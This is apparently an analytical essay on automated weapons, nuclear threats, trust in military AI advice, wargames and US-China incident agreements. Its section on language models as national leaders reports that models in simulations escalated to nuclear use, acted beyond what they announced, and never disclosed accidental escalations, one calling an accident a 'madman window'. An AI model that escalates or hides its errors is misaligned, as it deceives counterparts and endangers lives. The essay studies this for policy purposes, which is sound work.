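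The small sample probably doesn't fully explain why the MPs' estimates didn't change. The same survey detected a 3.6-point difference in the perceived chance of nuclear use between an openly nuclear threat and a vaguer one, so it would very likely have detected an effect of automation as large as the 12.3 points in the first public study. But the nine-point drop in the MPs' willingness represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

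Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. MPs may also be more confident that a government would test such a system before using it. A review of 162 paired experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found that the effects on officials and the public were almost always in the same direction. But other studies have found large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions.

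Much of the threat's effect came from Putin's explicit mention of nuclear weapons, whether or not a machine would launch them. Respondents first read that he had warned NATO not to attack and said Russian sensors could detect an attack. In the first study, 35% then thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO defied the warning. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56% did, and support for defying the warning fell from 54% to 45%.

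How much automation added to this depends on the measure. Compared with the vague warning, the explicit threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, and the automated threat raised it by 0.56, so automation accounts for about a third of the total effect. But the share of MPs who would support crossing the line fell by 13.3 percentage points in total, and automation accounts for about nine of those points, or two-thirds.

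In the public studies, explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for the threatening state. They made people see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending than the vague warning did. Automation did not significantly increase either effect, perhaps because alarm was already so high that it had little room to rise. A government that has already decided to make an open nuclear threat might therefore provoke little more foreign hostility by automating it.

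### Why people backed away

The first study roughly tests the earlier condition for a successful threat, which depends on p − q, where p is the chance of punishment for crossing the line and q is the chance of punishment even without crossing it. Automation raised the public's estimate of p by 12.3 points and of q by slightly more, so the gap hardly changed and people had no more reason to comply. Yet the share strongly opposed to crossing the line nearly doubled.

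The MPs' answers don't fit the formula any better. Their average estimates imply a gap of 12.2 points under Putin's control and 10.9 points under automation, and neither underlying estimate changed significantly. The MPs were less willing to cross the line under automation, even though their own estimates imply that complying was no more useful.

Averaging may explain part of the puzzle. If automation raised p for half the public and q for the other half, the first half would have more reason to comply and the second half less, while the average gap stayed the same. Also, support for crossing the line stayed between 42% and 47% in the first study, so many of the newly "strongly opposed" may already have had doubts.

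Schwartz and Horowitz find that perceived credibility accounts for over 25% of automation's effect on the public's willingness to comply, leaving most of the effect unexplained. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the type of threat but could not randomly assign how credible people found it.

Fear of an accident may explain some of the remaining effect, if respondents assumed that backing down would get the machine switched off. Putin's announcement did not include that promise, and the survey asked about mistaken use only for the case in which NATO stayed behind the line, so the answers cannot show whether respondents assumed this.

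Schwartz and Horowitz propose that automation made the MPs less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer as they could with a person. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because being wrong might bring an infinite loss. A cautious MP would accept the limited loss of abandoning Estonia to avoid a possible nuclear war. But an unpredictable machine might also launch if NATO complied. The wager favors backing down only if the MP thinks that doing so makes disaster less likely, and the MPs' estimates suggest that automation did not make backing down more effective at preventing it.

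The argument is stronger if it is about the damage D rather than the probabilities. If nobody can persuade a computer to stop after one missile, the expected damage from a launch is greater. With a gap of 12 percentage points, complying reduces the expected damage by 12 when D is 100 and by 18 when D is 150. This would explain why people complied more without seeing a larger gap, but the surveys did not ask how far respondents expected a nuclear exchange to escalate.

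Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which people blamed harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. MPs might likewise feel much more responsible for a launch that follows their vote to send aircraft than for a mistaken launch after they vote against sending them. If so, they would give p more weight than q, and raising both equally would make them more cautious.

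Finally, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs might find it easier to back down if they could justify it to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated threat. This fits the MPs' answers well, because it would make them more willing to back down without changing their estimates of the danger. It cannot explain the public's answers, since ordinary respondents did not have to face voters. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling some respondents that the machine would stay on regardless of what NATO did. Fear of an accident would then give them no reason to comply, but the political excuse would still be available.

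If people do neglect q, an opaque machine could coerce them more effectively than the formula predicts, at least for a while. But the surveys asked about defending Estonia, not about attacking the launch system first, which was the option that made an opaque machine so dangerous to its owner in the earlier example.

### Error rates and accountability

*Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans about a UN-mandated military operation in which a commander could use either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Different groups read different information about how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and who would be responsible for civilian deaths. Respondents then chose between the drones.

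Most respondents disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support rose quickly if they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Stating that military commanders would be responsible for mistakes had no clear effect. This is surprising, because in a 2020 poll about 53% of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. Respondents may have assumed that commanders would be responsible anyway, or they may endorse accountability as a reason even though it has little influence on their opinion.

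This suggests that a government might reassure others more with evidence of a low error rate than with a promise to accept responsibility. But the respondents were choosing a weapon for a commander to use, before anything had gone wrong. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment were judging a rival's weapon after it had killed Americans, and they judged the machine more harshly. A navy might therefore win public approval at home for an unmanned vessel that rarely makes mistakes but still face a worse reaction abroad when the vessel does make one.

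### Trust in one's own machines

An owner may trust a machine too much and act on its mistakes, or trust it too little and ignore a correct warning. Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who received advice from a person or an algorithm and had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

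Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants identified each aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail within 10 seconds, received a recommendation that might be wrong, and could then change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because the advice was wrong in only some trials. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

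Better training may be part of the reason, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. Skill alone probably does not explain the difference between the groups, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

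The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that their adviser had been through extensive testing and training, compared with 4.6% when the testing and training were still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. This is encouraging for decision-support systems, because an officer can use a test record without understanding how the software works.

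The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice from the algorithm at about the same rate, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. However, these "rejections" seem to include people who kept their answer because the algorithm already agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to match it, and the number of trials is close to what one would expect if they had counted every piece of algorithmic advice in the easier rounds. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer.

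Kahn and colleagues note that distrust of correct information can be deadly, as with the Vincennes. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports experimental evidence that American service members can be skeptical of working alongside AI, and that their willingness to do so depends on technical performance, oversight and the type of operation.

The aircraft task covers people who trust a machine too much by following a wrong recommendation, but not those who fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The cadets also did not face a commander who wanted hundreds of targets approved by evening. Kahn and colleagues point out that even people with sound judgment could make the same errors under procedures that call for too much trust in an algorithm.

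Attitudes may also have changed since some of these surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects people to trust a technology too much early on, then to go through "trust gaps", periods when it works better than they believe. Experts who have since watched AI speed up targeting in a real war might answer the 2022 questions differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

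### Whether an explanation would change the answer

None of these experiments varied whether a weapon's owner could explain what the weapon had done. The accident experiment compared AI-enabled weapons with human operators, but an accident caused by a frightened sailor may be harder to explain than one caused by a simple automated gun. In the Estonia scenario, the machine followed a rule that Putin had announced. The team games in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew.

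A direct test would describe the same accidental killing in four ways, varying whether a person or a machine was responsible and whether the state that owned the weapon could explain the cause. If experts punish machine accidents because they suspect that someone secretly ordered the attack, a convincing explanation should reduce support for retaliation. If they object to letting machines kill, the explanation should make little difference, and it might even increase that support by showing that officials could have found the fault before they deployed the weapon.

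Such a test would need many respondents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support for retaliation from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 people in each of two groups. Testing whether an explanation helps a machine's owner 10 points more than it helps a human operator's government would take roughly 780 people in each of four groups. That is more than 3,000 people in all, while the House of Commons has only 650 members. Showing each person several versions, as the MP study did, would reduce the number needed.

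The survey would also have to leave respondents unsure whether a killing was an accident and whether the owner's explanation is true, because a real government would be arguing about those questions. Researchers could show respondents the rival's denial and an incomplete technical record, then ask how likely they think it is that someone gave an order. Asking separately whether to retaliate would help distinguish suspicion from anger at the use of the machine.

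Choosing the respondents is just as difficult. American experts can help predict how Washington would react to a Chinese or Russian accident, but if an American vessel fired, officials in Beijing or Moscow would judge the incident. Horowitz and Kahn's survey included 1,000 urban adults each from China and Russia, but they were asked to identify aircraft, not whether they would believe an American explanation.

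## Wargames and simulated crises

In a wargame, unlike a survey, people play officials, argue with their teammates and then deal with the consequences of their decisions. This is closer to how governments work, but each session takes hours of experts' time, so even a large study may have only a few dozen teams.

### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

The Stanford game in *Human vs. Machine* resembles the patrol-boat case more closely than any of the surveys. Its 214 players, who had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, formed 48 teams. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*.

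Each team played senior officials advising the American president. In the scenario, the United States has sent an aircraft carrier group toward Taiwan after large Chinese exercises. Boats from China's maritime militia crowd the American ships and fire light weapons at a helicopter. The group's commander asks to switch on a new AI-enabled system that coordinates the defenses of all the ships and can fire with or without human approval. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

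In the first half of the game, the teams recommended rules for using the system. Some teams read that it had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others read 95–99%. The briefings also differed on whether the crew had only basic training or had practiced in stressful conditions. Neither difference significantly affected the recommendations. But if half the teams read each version, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 40 percentage points or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

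In the second half, the president uses the system regardless of what the team advised. Three days later, one of its destroyers opens fire on the militia boats and causes many casualties. The teams learned that the system had not performed as intended, but not why. Some teams then read that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others read that China had condemned the attack, called for calm and withdrawn its boats. This difference did significantly affect the teams' responses.

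The published results include little about how the players tried to reassure Beijing. Teams could choose "diplomacy" or "economic incentives", the only responses in the second half that the researchers classed as de-escalatory, but the paper does not report how many did. The list of responses did not include apologizing, paying compensation, sharing records or switching the system off. Teams could have written these into their plans, but the paper does not count them.

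The researchers classed gathering foreign intelligence and "preserve status quo/deter" as aggressive, so a team could raise its aggression score just by asking for better information. By this measure, teams that had been aggressive in the first half had a 94% chance of being aggressive in the second, and even teams that had been de-escalatory had a 65% chance.

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a later session in which the players were Chinese military leaders. All the groups required a human to give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. The designers had scripted a malfunction in which the system killed American troops anyway, so the malfunction is not evidence that human approval fails in practice. It does illustrate the awkward position of a government that can truthfully say it required human approval but must admit that the requirement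 did not work.

Breaking Defense (2024) reports that experts in another game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, did favor a form of reassurance. They wanted the United States to adopt safety rules for its unmanned craft even if China would not.

### A blockade by one destroyer

The Stanford game had an automated weapon on only one side. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which China, the United States and American allies all had large autonomous forces. Junichi Fukuda recounts the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

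China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. American and Japanese warships then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defenses set to fully autonomous mode, and China only watched.

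China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

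The blockade is a good example of a software-directed move that a rival could not interpret. Fukuda attributes the escalation partly to such confusion and partly to the low psychological barrier to attacking unmanned craft. The second cause seems to have led more directly to the deaths. China may have thought sinking an unmanned ship carried little risk because it did not realize how the allies would respond. That would be inadvertent escalation in Posen's sense, and it could have happened even if people had made every decision.

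RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda's account does not make clear where this happened, and a blockade and a submarine campaign would normally leave leaders some time to think.

The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. A government might reduce autonomy to signal restraint, but a rival cannot easily see a software setting. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially de-escalatory ones, though this is a judgment about future systems because the machines in the game were imaginary. For example, a crew might relax when a rival ship covers its guns, while recognition software might register only the same warship at the same distance.

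RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines make up most of the force, and much more likely when machines make the decisions and people make up most of the force. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the allies' caution left China to decide when to escalate.

### Two sensible rules that escalate together

Two automated forces can escalate even if each follows a rule that works well on its own. Suppose two rival navies each have an unmanned vessel in the same strait. Each vessel can patrol, track another vessel with radar, aim its weapons, fire a warning shot, or fire to hit. Both follow the rule "if a foreign vessel comes close, stay one step above it". Against a fishing boat this is safe, because the vessel tracks the boat, the boat does nothing, and the encounter goes no further. But when the two unmanned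 vessels meet:

1. A wave pushes vessel A toward vessel B, and B starts tracking it.
2. A detects B's radar and aims its weapons.
3. B detects this and fires a warning shot.
4. A fires to hit.

If each response takes five seconds, the encounter goes from patrol to combat in 20 seconds. If an officer had ten minutes to approve each step, the same escalation would take 40 minutes, and either side could stop it by refusing approval. The rule is safe only if the other vessel stays a step behind. If both vessels had matched each other, neither would have gone beyond patrolling.

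Afterwards, both navies could have complete records and still disagree about who was to blame. Each could truthfully show that its vessel had only responded to the other. An engineer who had seen both rules could have predicted the clash. If the vessels used learned models with no written rule, testing each one against passive boats would not reveal the problem. Engineers might have to test the two vessels together, which rival navies would be unlikely to allow.

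Keating cites Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who draws a comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes. Unlike deaths in a naval clash, those losses were reversible, and the index recovered in less than an hour.

Software can also send an alarming signal while solving a practical problem for its own side. In an example from the nuclear policy scholar Stephen Herzog, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The reassignment makes sense as a way to destroy the target, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

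### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. In an early experiment, summarized by Stanford HAI, all five models tested showed some escalation, and some runs ended in nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

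On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear warnings. Payne calls the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). In the table, an action matches an announcement if the two are within 50 points of each other on Payne's escalation scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

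| Model | Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Actions that matched its announcement | Actions that went further than announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 72% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times by accident | 75% | 10% |

Claude's announcements were less reliable at middle levels of escalation than at low ones, a difference the averages don't show. They matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. A rival that judged Claude by its early record would therefore have trusted its announcements just when they became unreliable.

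None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led the other side to de-escalate on the next turn only 27% of the time. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming program and has tested models in her own games, said in a quote carried by Futurism, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

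But the rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. On each turn, the state that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only once someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, players also read that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". People playing under these rules might use nuclear weapons more often than real leaders would, though probably not in 95% of games.

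The rules do not explain why the models behaved so differently from one another, or why GPT-5.2 changed so much between scenarios. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

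### Accidents that no model disclosed

Payne's game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear warnings or above, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The model was told that this had been an accident, but its rival saw only the more severe action. This put the model in much the same position as the government in the patrol-boat case.

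Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their rivals, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some of their private reasoning treated the accident as an advantage. GPT-5.2 wrote that one had opened a "'madman' window", because its rival might now believe that it would escalate unpredictably. (A model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its choice.)

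The models' silence may have been less foolish than it looks, because they could not make a disclosure credible by offering records, accepting an inspection or withdrawing a weapon in response to the accident. But most of the governments in the real incidents denied intent, so on this point the models are a poor guide to how states behave.

The rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. But Payne's figures imply that models went further than announced about 105 times in roughly 650 decisions. At most 46 of those 105 could have been accidents, so a rival that assumed intent would have been right more often than not. Still, a model's own recent accident was evidence that its rival might have accidents too.

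In the two most severe accidents, the game ended that same turn, which left no time for explanations. In one, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned them into all-out nuclear war. In the other, it had chosen a final nuclear warning.

### Instructions and settings that reduce escalation

A model's setup affects how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, to repeat part of the early experiment. The model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version ten times.

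With the original instructions and settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Reducing the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) from 1 to nearly 0 lowered the score by 48%. Instructing the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. A more general instruction to balance its goals against the risks lowered the score by 28%. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

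Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model, though they chose it partly because they expected it to be harder to restrain than larger ones. Even with the best settings, escalation increased over the 14 days, but more slowly.

They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was generally the most restrained model and lost every time it played another model. If restraint puts a government at a disadvantage in a real dispute, it may be tempted to change the software's instructions. Its rival would have no easy way to tell, and so would have little reason to believe a promise that the software is instructed to de-escalate unless the government let someone inspect the system.

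### What the simulations reveal about states

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide to launch nuclear weapons, so it treats studies like Payne's as hypothetical. It argues that the greater danger is AI making people more likely to choose war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that wargames produce data about people. Human players bring habits and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers, and researchers learn from how they decide as well as what they decide.

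Payne agrees that nobody proposes giving language models control of nuclear weapons, but thinks the models could help researchers explore many more crises than people have time to play. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly warns that refusing to use AI for analysis would mean relying on narrower evidence and smaller samples. Another War on the Rocks essay argues that wargames need AI players because real staffs will use AI, but that researchers must calibrate those players first.

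More games with one model would not solve the critics' problem, because they would only describe that model more precisely, and it may be unusual. Calibrating models against human players is a better answer, and the Stanford researchers attempted it by having three models from 2023 and 2024 simulate teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o only 9. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or that all were "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a more capable model does not necessarily behave more like a person.

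The rate of nuclear use in Payne's study is therefore evidence about three models under particular rules, not about how a government would respond to an act its rival could not explain. The accidents are more relevant to that question, although models played both sides.

GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines is also relevant to opaque automation, because officials may ask such models for advice even if they never let them command anything. Officials who had tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines would have concluded that it was usually cautious. They could have honestly told a rival this, and then received very different advice from the model as an ultimatum was about to expire.

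## Agreements and procedures for explaining incidents

The language models in Payne's game could not back up a claim that an escalation had been accidental. Governments can arrange in advance how to support such a claim, and since the Cuban missile crisis they have agreed on several ways to handle dangerous military acts. Parts of these agreements would still work for a state that cannot explain what its own weapon did, though nobody designed them for that case.

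### Hotlines, naval rules and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teletype hotline in June 1963, after some of their leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement required each government to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either government to send messages, reply to them or tell the truth.

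Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war against Egypt. Johnson could only guess why Israel had attacked, but he knew what he had ordered the American aircraft to do, and Kosygin needed to know that.

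A crisis communications link helps only if the other side answers. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officers may be reluctant to talk before their leaders have settled on a position.

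A less famous agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, comes closest to addressing weapons whose behavior a state cannot explain. Each promised to notify the other immediately, even before it knew the cause, of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

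The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships from harassing, and sometimes hitting, each other. Ships had to stay well clear and signal their maneuvers. Crews were not allowed to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review complaints. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, two large fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean for weeks without a serious collision, and historians give the agreement some of the credit. But the agreement covered only the high seas, and it could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

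Most of the 1972 rules can be applied without knowing the motive. Aiming a gun at a passing ship, for example, breaks the rules whether the gunner meant to threaten the ship or was careless.

Missile-launch notification is less useful here. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. This makes tests less alarming, but governments cannot give advance notice of accidental launches. An accidental launch could even cause more alarm than it would without the agreement, because an unannounced launch looks more hostile when a state reliably announces its tests.

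### What an Autonomous Incidents Agreement would have to contain

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. The agreement would be a confidence-building measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that such measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits on weapons.

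A forum would not help much immediately after a shooting, so the agreement would need a duty to report at once. The 1971 wording is a good model because "unexplained" describes the event, not the technology. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would invite an argument about whether the weapon was autonomous, and it would not cover an officer who fires because a decision-support system flagged a boat.

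Engineers would have to put numbers on some of the naval rules before automated vessels could follow them. The 1972 agreement required ships to stay well clear but set no minimum distance, because captains could judge what that meant. Automated vessels would need a figure, such as two nautical miles. The other navy could then measure violations on its radar, but it would also know exactly how close its ships could come without breaking the rule. The ban on aiming weapons would be easier to apply. It would have ended the exchange at the second step in the earlier example of two unmanned vessels that each stayed one step above the other.

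The agreement should also require permission to fire to expire unless it is renewed. For example, each vessel could lose the ability to fire unless its commanders renew permission every six hours. A simple timer outside the learned model can enforce this, so engineers can check the timer even if they don't understand the recognition software. However, an enemy could disarm the vessels by jamming their radios for six hours, and some navies would probably refuse the rule for that reason.

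Finally, the officer who answers the call must have the authority to stop the vessels. If he first has to reach a minister, the vessels may fire again before anyone orders them to stop.

### American rules and international declarations

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must stop or get instructions from an operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

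The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020, including traceability. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes traceability as training personnel in the skills and methods they need to deploy AI, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to reconstruct why a vessel fired.

American policy has since put more weight on speed. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth called for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI and foresaw using AI agents for tasks up to "kill chain execution".

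Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It asks them to use methods their own personnel can audit and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It is not binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. It also creates no duty to tell a foreign government about an accident. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version does not.

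At the third summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the closing document, Hiebert reports. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. The United States had signed the previous summit's document in 2024, and China had endorsed the one before that. The 2026 document drew on the work of an expert commission that wanted to bar AI from authorizing nuclear strikes and to create a permanent dialogue on military AI. Because the document was voluntary, American and Chinese signatures would have done little to help the caller in the patrol-boat case, but a permanent dialogue might have given the two navies somewhere to negotiate stronger rules.

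### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They did not sign a treaty or set up any way to check compliance, and the statement does not cover conventional weapons such as an armed patrol vessel.

The two countries went further in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue. Afterwards they published nearly identical sentences on what they had agreed. In China's version, carried in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and to "a bilateral communication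 channel for AI incidents". The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

The two governments have therefore committed to the channel in writing, but with little detail. Neither government's sentence defines an incident, names the offices that will answer, or mentions weapons. A ChinaTechNews headline compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, but the published wording could equally describe a line for reporting cyberattacks by commercial AI models.

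China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter more for an incident at sea, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details. In a Russian report in mid-November, Tserkovny (2026) cited the South China Morning Post as saying that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks.

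The November 2026 understanding rests mostly on what officials said. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving three versions, some broader than others. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an unmanned vessel shot at a patrol boat on its own, that would violate the first version but probably not the other two. None of the three specifies whether a person must approve an attack or only be able to stop it.

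Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement therefore ties hands only weakly, because a government suffers little for breaking a promise if nobody can show what it promised.

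### Reassurance without an explanation

Nuclear arms control has relied on things inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the two apart. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software, and Fujimoto and Benz do not think research on the inner workings of neural networks is mature enough to provide one.

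Promises about weapons' locations and officials' actions are easier to check. The table compares six measures a government could offer without knowing why its weapon fired.

| Measure | Cost to an honest state | How a dishonest state could abuse it | What the rival can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping automated weapons away from the rival's forces | Gaps in its patrols | Move crewed ships into the space the rival leaves | Distances, by radar |
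| Announcing where the weapons may fire | The rival learns where it can push | Draw the zone over disputed waters | A violation, but only after a shot |
| Withdrawing the whole class after an incident | Loss of the fleet for weeks or months | Strike once, then withdraw | That vessels have left, but not which software remains in use |
| Paying compensation without admitting fault | Money, even if the victim provoked the shot | Treat the payment as the price of an attack | That the money has arrived |
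| Sealed recorders | Some exposure of its sensors | Hide the recorder or feed it false data | That nobody broke the seal |
| A joint inquiry | Secrets and embarrassment | Delay, or limit what inspectors see | Whether its own experts got access |

Distance is valuable mainly because it gives the other side time to respond. Suppose a vessel can fire five miles and has promised to stay ten miles from foreign boats. If it approaches a stationary boat at 30 knots, it needs ten minutes to get from the ten-mile limit to firing range, which gives the boat's crew enough time to call the vessel's owner or start moving away.

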